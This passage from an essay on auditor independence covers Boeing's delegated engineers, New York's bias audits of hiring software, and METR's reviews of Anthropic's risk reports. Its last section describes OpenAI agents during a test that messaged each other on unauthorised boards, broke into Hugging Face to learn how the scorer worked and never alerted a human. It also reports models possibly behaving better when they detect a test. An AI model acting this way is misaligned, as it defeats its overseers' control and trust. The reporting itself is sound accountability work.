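- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command.
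- The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond.

The first two provisions address the engineers' incentives, and the last would have applied directly to the four-second assumption. But manufacturers still pay them. In February 2021 the inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure the engineers' independence.

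The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised the delegated engineers' reporting lines, which made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide who loses work first. The panel also described a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees believed.

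In January 2024, the month before that report, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts. This production error led the FAA to look more closely at Boeing's factories, and in September 2025 the agency proposed fines of about $3.1 million. According to the FAA, one of Boeing's delegated employees had decided that a MAX did not meet the standards, and a Boeing employee with no part in the delegated work pressed them to sign it off so that the company could deliver on schedule.

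## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain software to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The auditors can't rule that software fails to meet a standard, as Boeing's delegated engineers could with an aircraft, because the city sets no limit on how unequal the software's results may be.

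### Which software needs an audit

The law and its rules, collected in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), apply to tools that use machine learning, statistics or artificial intelligence to give each candidate a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that wrote the rules and enforces the law, defines this phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it does one of three things:

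- It relies on the software's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule other conclusions. DCWP gave auditors the example of staff who choose ten applicants and then let software remove those who are not a "good fit".

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and two interviewers' scores 30% each. The employer needs an audit, but it wouldn't need one if it weighted the three scores equally, even though the software may reject almost the same people. The employer sets the weights, and applicants can't see them.

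The auditor must not work for the employer or the software's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

### A ratio of 0.67

The auditor has to compare candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For software that selects people, she calculates

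selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 20 of 100 in another, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. American employment lawyers often compare such ratios with 0.8, the threshold in a rule of thumb from federal practice known as the four-fifths rule. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that the selection method may disadvantage a group and that someone should investigate. Here, the software would have had to select 24 people from the second group to reach 0.8.

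Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other threshold. An auditor who reports an impact ratio of 0.67 has done what the law requires, and needn't object to the number or find out what caused it. The employer can keep using the software because DCWP requires no particular action whatever the result, though laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rules include an invented audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The example includes no comment on that figure.

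A low ratio can arise by chance, which is a reason not to treat every one as a failure. If the software selected 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another, the ratio would be 0.67, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the software treated both groups alike. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A competent auditor would point out this difference, but the city does not require statistical significance.

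An impact ratio near 1 can also mislead. If software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this method can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each. Half of each group scores 40. The other half scores 90 in the first group and 60 in the second. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But an employer who interviews only applicants who score above 80 will interview nobody from the second group.

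Employers may also share an audit that pools their data, if each has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's software selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. Other employers using the same tool together select 40% of 4,900 men and 39% of 4,900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.97, and the first employer may publish that figure.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary includes the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

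### Few audits, and hardly any low ratios

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13, about 3%. In nearly all the audits, the reported impact ratios were above 0.8.

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have given it too little weight to need an audit. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have hidden the report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers who comply but can't tell which of the rest are violating the law.

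The high ratios are just as hard to interpret. The software may have treated groups fairly equally, or vendors may have adjusted it to stay above 0.8. Employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish them. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for repeated violations, or in theory up to $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.67 would help someone bring one. An employer might therefore prefer to risk the fine, or to give the software less weight in hiring decisions until the law no longer applied.

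Lara Groves and four colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits for "Auditing Work" (2024). They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of auditing. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Groves and colleagues also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of the software so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. In its notice of the final rules, the city said it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus" after comments from employers, developers, law firms and advocacy groups. These interviews can show how people in a new trade understand their work, but 16 are too few to measure how often auditors gave in to clients.

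Later counts were also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), citing Groves and colleagues, reports 19 published audits in the first six months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The law itself may have caused part of the shortfall. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the rules. If they dropped biased software, applicants may have benefited even if no auditor had objected to it. But human recruiters can be biased too, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for them, so nobody knows whether those applicants were better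 off.

Publishing the audits was supposed to let applicants avoid biased software, and so encourage employers to choose fairer tools. But applicants can't avoid biased software if they never receive a notice.

### The state comptroller's second look

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the required information, as Timko and Schmidt report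 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both accounts come from firms that advise employers on the law and stand to gain from making enforcement sound imminent.

The companies didn't pay DCWP's staff, so fees can't explain why the staff found so little. The comptroller blamed their methods, because they hadn't used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped them judge the statistics. This looks like a failure to notice and classify problems. But the comptroller's 17 problems were only potential violations that nobody has ruled on, so the count isn't a verified error rate. The review of published audits also doesn't cover employers who posted none.

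DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and few arrived. The comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the agency could act without a complaint. The law's text supports the comptroller at least on lawsuits, since it lets the city sue to correct any violation and doesn't mention complaints.

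DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and consult the technology office. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found, although it said it might review some of those.

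The agency has since gained new leaders and more staff. Sam Levine became commissioner in January 2026, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists discrimination by AI among his interests. In September he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The agency also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that could harm consumers or workers. Its largest settlement that autumn, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay rather than hiring software.

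More analysts could help DCWP notice bad audits, but they can't treat a correctly calculated impact ratio of 0.67 as a violation of Local Law 144. In August 2026, DCWP's web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, showed no change to the rules and still gave 5 July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin".

### Client pressure or the lack of a standard

The career-incentive account has some support. An auditor who insists on separate figures for each employer, or adds a paragraph about a low ratio, may lose the next contract. That loss could be large if the client is a vendor whose audit serves many employers. By DeAngelo's reasoning, an auditor with few other clients has little other business to lose if it is caught being lenient, and the small number of published audits suggests that many auditors had few clients.

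Most of the evidence concerns employers' incentives rather than auditors'. Employers decide whether the law applies to them and can withhold a bad report. Auditors can't publicly challenge software that nobody hires them to examine, however willing they are to do so.

For the audits that are published, the professional-norms account better explains the lack of objections. The rules set no threshold, so an auditor can't report that one was breached. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to gather and how to interpret it. They don't specify whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had asked the city to clarify what an adequate audit was, in a submission printed in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules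 Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*.

Some auditors set stricter standards of their own. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by auditors who had published reports under the law, adds checks on how the company governs the software and assesses its risks. Other auditors could calculate only the required ratios and still call the result a bias audit. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, note that AI auditing in general has no agreed pass mark and too few people with recognised credentials. They warn that bodies competing to train and certify auditors may lower their standards to offer a cheaper, faster service. If they do, weak norms would make the financial pressure worse, because a client could choose the least demanding auditor without it being obvious that the auditor was a bad one.

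Some auditors have openly criticised the law itself. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe problems with its data requirements and impact ratios, although their company, Eticas.ai, developed software to help employers comply with it. But criticising a law is less likely to lose an auditor a contract than criticising a client, and auditors might earn more if the city required broader audits.

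Adding a failing grade would give auditors something to object to, but might not be enough. Gujarat had clear pollution limits, yet auditors whom the plants chose and paid still invented readings just below them. If New York banned software with a ratio below 0.8 and let employers choose the auditor, some auditors might look for a time period or a pool of employers that produced 0.81. Researchers could check whether published ratios already cluster just above 0.8. A cluster wouldn't show that auditors were responsible, since vendors can also adjust their software to reach 0.8.

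None of these studies compares an auditor's figures with a second calculation from the same records, or a draft report with the version the client posted. They also don't show how many audits employers commissioned and then withheld, or whether auditors who reported low ratios lost clients. Researchers could learn more from a fairly cheap experiment that gives several auditors the same hiring records, with a known disparity, and randomly assigns either the vendor or a public fund as the apparent client. They could also give half of each group a written standard for when to object to a ratio, then compare what the auditors wrote.

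## METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research

New York's bias auditors have no threshold to apply to the software they examine, but Anthropic has set thresholds for its own models. In 2026 METR, an outside organisation, twice reviewed the company's claims about one danger, AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The claims it reviewed appear in Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company rates the dangers of its models and gives its reasons.

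In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains why automated research and development (R&D) worries people. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. When a model takes over much of the coding and experimenting, the next model arrives sooner and takes over still more. Each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next. Anthropic has therefore set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

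The threshold is an early warning. A company could cross it while the chance of a catastrophe was still low, so "the risk is low" and "we have not crossed the threshold" are separate safety claims, and an auditor can accept one and dispute the other.

### The February report and its staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating R&D in any field. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

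Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

An invented example shows how much each fault matters. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. Nineteen say no, one leaves the question blank, and the company reports 20 noes. Even 20 genuine noes would prove little about the whole staff. If 14% of all employees thought the answer was yes, a random sample of 20 would still contain no yes about one time in twenty, and the chance is almost the same for a sample of 19. But the miscount still matters, because readers find a unanimous result impressive and an employee who skips an awkward question may be the one who would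 have said yes. METR treated Anthropic's miscount as a fault in how it presented its evidence, separate from the faults in its reasoning.

A bigger sample would not have solved the problem, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR had found this in a 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had cut their time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. The trial used models from early 2025, so it can't show how much newer ones help, but it shows that sincere users can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR is also wary of its own surveys. The median respondent in METR (2026) said AI made them work three times as fast, and METR listed reasons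 to doubt the size of such answers.

METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research. AI might greatly speed up research well before that point, which could also be dangerous. By the autumn, the two organizations were arguing almost entirely about this acceleration.

### Rejecting the argument and accepting the conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of those fields.

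A true conclusion can have a bad argument behind it. How far a piece of evidence should move a reader depends on a ratio:

strength of evidence = chance of seeing it if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false

Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a model can't automate research. If it can't, there is a 95% chance that all the staff surveyed would say so. If it can, there is still a 60% chance that they would all say it can't, because they judge badly. The survey then has a strength of about 1.6 (95% divided by 60%) and raises the reader's confidence only to 93%. Technical tests with a strength of 10 would then raise it to 99%. The numbers are invented, but they show how METR could consistently dismiss the survey and share Anthropic's confidence.

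Some of METR's evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its claim. The lack of reports of automated research is stronger evidence after three months of public use than on the day of release. On METR's view, Anthropic's claim was correct, but Anthropic had not yet shown this when it made the claim. NASA's managers also made a decision on thin evidence, then treated each safe flight as support for it. That history is a good reason for an auditor to record a weak argument even when nothing has gone wrong, since the company may use the same kind of survey for a more capable model.

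The May review was therefore a challenge, though anyone who counted only bottom lines would have recorded it as agreement.

METR published the review in two versions. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and METR recommends reading that version. The updated version covers the report as it stood on 27 April, with changes that METR expected Anthropic to publish, and an appendix describes how the two versions differ. Publishing both lets outsiders see what Anthropic changed during the review. METR reached the same verdict on the argument in both, so the changes did not resolve its main objection.

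### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026 and rated the risk from automated R&D as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, says this rating "stays" where it was, though with noticeably less conviction. METR gives the February rating as "very low", which would make the new rating an increase. According to the commentary, Anthropic's best tests had saturated, meaning its models now scored too high for the tests to show much about the models' limits.

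Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged. Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which put the company still below its threshold.

METR also read the private version, which Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports was worded less definitely than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a sentence missing from the public version. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative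 than "less than two".

At a speed-up of 1.97, a company's progress in one year falls about 11 days short of two years' worth, a difference too small for anyone to measure.

On these figures, the public statement was not false, and a review that checked only whether it was true would have produced no finding. But the statement left out how close the company thought it was. Andersen had similarly softened a slide for Enron's directors, but they saw only the milder version, whereas METR could compare both texts. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL.

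In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

"Plausible" is a modest claim, and how much it matters depends on who has the burden of proof. If the errors in an estimate of 1.97 are as likely to be high as low and are typically about 0.2, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 44%. The chance is smaller if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, but still not negligible. A company that takes precautions unless it can show it is below the line would act on such a figure, while one that waits for proof that it has crossed could carry on. Thiokol's managers faced the same question about the cold and ended up demanding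 proof of failure. The first rule makes more sense for an early warning, because waiting for proof would delay the warning until after the line had been crossed.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could say more than this because it had studied the acceleration of Anthropic's AI research from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, reports that METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used in training, internal surveys, counts of code and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. They also held about 15 interviews with important Anthropic staff, which excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

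The main estimate uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests, Anthropic's version of one published by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. The threshold of 2 is well inside the interval, so the test scores don't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's broader judgement, shared by most but not all of its staff on the project, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

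The estimate depends on which models it includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. An auditor limited to public models would have reached a lower number. A review can also become outdated quickly, since METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared after Anthropic had trained at least two better ones.

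The estimated acceleration depends just as much on what counts as the normal pace. METR notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the measured one, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving less at other work. But METR says it may also have underestimated the change, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has at times lagged behind models' practical effects.

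METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute (the computing power used to train models) faster than before. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. This share matters because Rodriguez describes the threshold as a speed-up caused by AI. If AI is responsible for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone takes the pace to about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If the true total is 2.5, which is also inside the interval, AI alone takes it to 2.2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had apparently already crossed the threshold. The official review called this only "plausible", and it covered the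 models of July.

### What other measures of speed could show

Anthropic had other figures on how much AI contributed to its research, and they seemed to show very different amounts. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait as long as before for an experiment to finish.

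In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, under human supervision. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index is closer to the kind of evidence METR asked for in May, when it recommended indicators that would show changes earlier than a survey would.

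The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research goes, however. If tasks are done one after another and the 26% that Claude leads took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, people would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast with AI's help. This is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone.

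Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure in July to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher, assuming that the quality and wordiness of the code had not changed. He said this was his opinion and that others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling researchers' output need not double a company's progress, which also depends on computing power.

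### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication and used that right heavily. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the redactions affected the analysis of what might slow Anthropic down, so readers learn that METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but not much about why.

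METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that important findings depended on the missing material. It included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore tell that much of METR's challenge to Anthropic's claims was lost at publication, which they can rarely do. An auditor without the right to disclose redactions would have produced a short report and appeared to have found little.

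METR said that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. In May it had accepted Anthropic's conclusion while finding the published evidence inadequate. By the same standard, a careful reader in November could believe METR's estimate and still say that the published evidence did not establish it. Outsiders might still disagree if they had the full report, since METR says that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers are also unsure how to fit it together.

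Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

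The second reason is serious because, if a few methods explain much of the acceleration, publishing them would probably spread it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so we can't tell from its decision to redact which reason mattered more. A reader with no stake in Anthropic's business could judge whether redacting less would have been enough. The blogger thezvi backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see the full report.

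McCandlish didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's analysis of its speed, its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy (which contains the thresholds) and new security measures. To answer METR in that report, Anthropic would have to specify whether the factor of 2 counts all acceleration or only the part due to AI, and which earlier period it is measured against.

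### The reviews in which METR agreed

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's claims about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own inside a company. In the first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what was being withheld from the public.

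In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March (METR 2026). METR again read an unredacted text, and Anthropic again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR reportedly agreed that the risk was low, but worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test and that Anthropic might have missed some bad behaviour. METR also lists its own measurements of the model among its evidence.

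The October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was lighter and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company commented. In a heading apparently about this review, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes it as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

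| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR on the conclusion | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Broadly persuaded |
| March 2026, sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Reportedly agreed | Reservations about tests and missed behaviour |
| May 2026, automated R&D | Very low | Agreed, on other evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Apparently agreed | Questioned the method |
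| November 2026, automated R&D | Low, and research not yet twice as fast | Agreed on risk; thought the threshold might be crossed | Public report understated the acceleration |

METR has never rejected one of these overall risk ratings. The ratings may have been right, since nothing in the published evidence suggests that any of these models was close to causing a catastrophe. But an auditor who wanted to stay on good terms with a developer would also have reason to criticize its methods and accept its ratings, because criticism of a method is easier to accept than a statement that a model is dangerous. The main exception is METR's disagreement with a claim about the threshold, which had practical consequences because crossing the threshold is supposed to coincide with tighter security and monitoring.

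### Access as a substitute for a fee

METR states on its website that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has no fee to lose, but a developer can still decline to invite it back. METR (2025) wrote that it wanted to extend risk assessment across the industry, which it can't do from public information alone. There are few developers to assess, so each invitation is valuable to METR, as each client was to the small auditor in DeAngelo's account.

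In its May review, METR publicly accused Anthropic of poor analysis and a miscount, with no apparent benefit to its relations with the company. That would have been a strange choice if fear of losing access had governed METR's conduct. Anthropic then gave METR more access than before, and by October a METR team was working inside the company. METR therefore didn't lose access by criticizing this developer, but we can't tell from this what would have happened if it had called the risk high.

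The November finding was also less unwelcome to Anthropic than it looks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and McCandlish presented METR's work as an example of why outside evaluators are useful. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors may well like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as a year earlier, even if the finding embarrasses Amodei, who has asked the industry to slow down. METR's independence would be tested more if it concluded that Anthropic should withhold a finished model.

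The professional-norms account better explains METR's objections. In May, METR dismissed a staff survey that supported a reassuring conclusion. In November, it dismissed staff polls that pointed to an alarming one, although it noted that surveys and interviews were consistent with a doubling of the pace. An auditor protecting Anthropic would have had a reason to trust the May survey, and one trying to frighten the public would have had a reason to trust the November polls. METR had a low opinion of both, as its trial of programmers suggests it should.

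Researchers without METR's access raised much the same objection. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what Anthropic meant by a fourfold gain from its model Mythos, and its author thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. The author was not reviewing a risk report for Anthropic, so people in the field seem to share this standard. METR's staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to become harder and depends on computing power, but the internal evidence seems to have changed most of their minds.

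The same research norms may also narrow what METR treats as a finding. In its May summary, METR makes recommendations under the heading of risk reduction, but all of them are for better surveys and more informative indicators, not for changes in how Anthropic uses its models. I would expect such recommendations from people trained to ask whether evidence supports a conclusion, while an aviation inspector might have made different ones.

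Closer access could change those norms over time. During the 11 weeks, METR's staff met often with the two Anthropic researchers they considered best informed about measuring the speed-up. These researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. Examiners stationed in banks similarly relied on friendly managers to learn which documents existed. METR reports that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so whoever chose which details to supply, and when, had some influence over the answer, however honest they were.

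## OpenAI's outside investigation and the dismissal of three researchers

METR's work at Anthropic relied on employees who supplied and explained data. At OpenAI, METR's main technical contact lost his job. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined OpenAI's records and reported their findings in August. About five weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them say the company objected to how they had dealt with outside safety groups.

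### What OpenAI let the investigators examine

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let METR investigate. No government or court appointed the investigators. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, who had publicly called for an investigation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Greenblatt and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

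METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed in public. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would work. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on breaking into its own systems after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including a search for root causes, could take weeks or months.

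METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed because the records were too long for three people to read. For most of the reading, it used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model's analysis often favored the agents it was reading about, and said it could not rule out deliberate deception.

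OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. OpenAI redacted much less than Anthropic did from METR's report in November. But the agreement had already excluded training, safeguards and the extent of the security failure, the subjects OpenAI might have most wanted to redact.

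METR acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relations with developers, and that it worried a harsh report would discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. This is direct evidence that an auditor can feel something like commercial pressure even when it takes no fee. Outsiders can't tell which passages METR softened. But an auditor concerned only with keeping its access would probably not have published the footnote.

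OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time. METR had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside METR's scope, so METR's report can't serve as an audit of OpenAI's. METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some of the technical timeline, and itself studied the agents' goals and how they cooperated. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. METR did not judge in its report whether OpenAI had been careful enough.

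### What the investigators learned from staff

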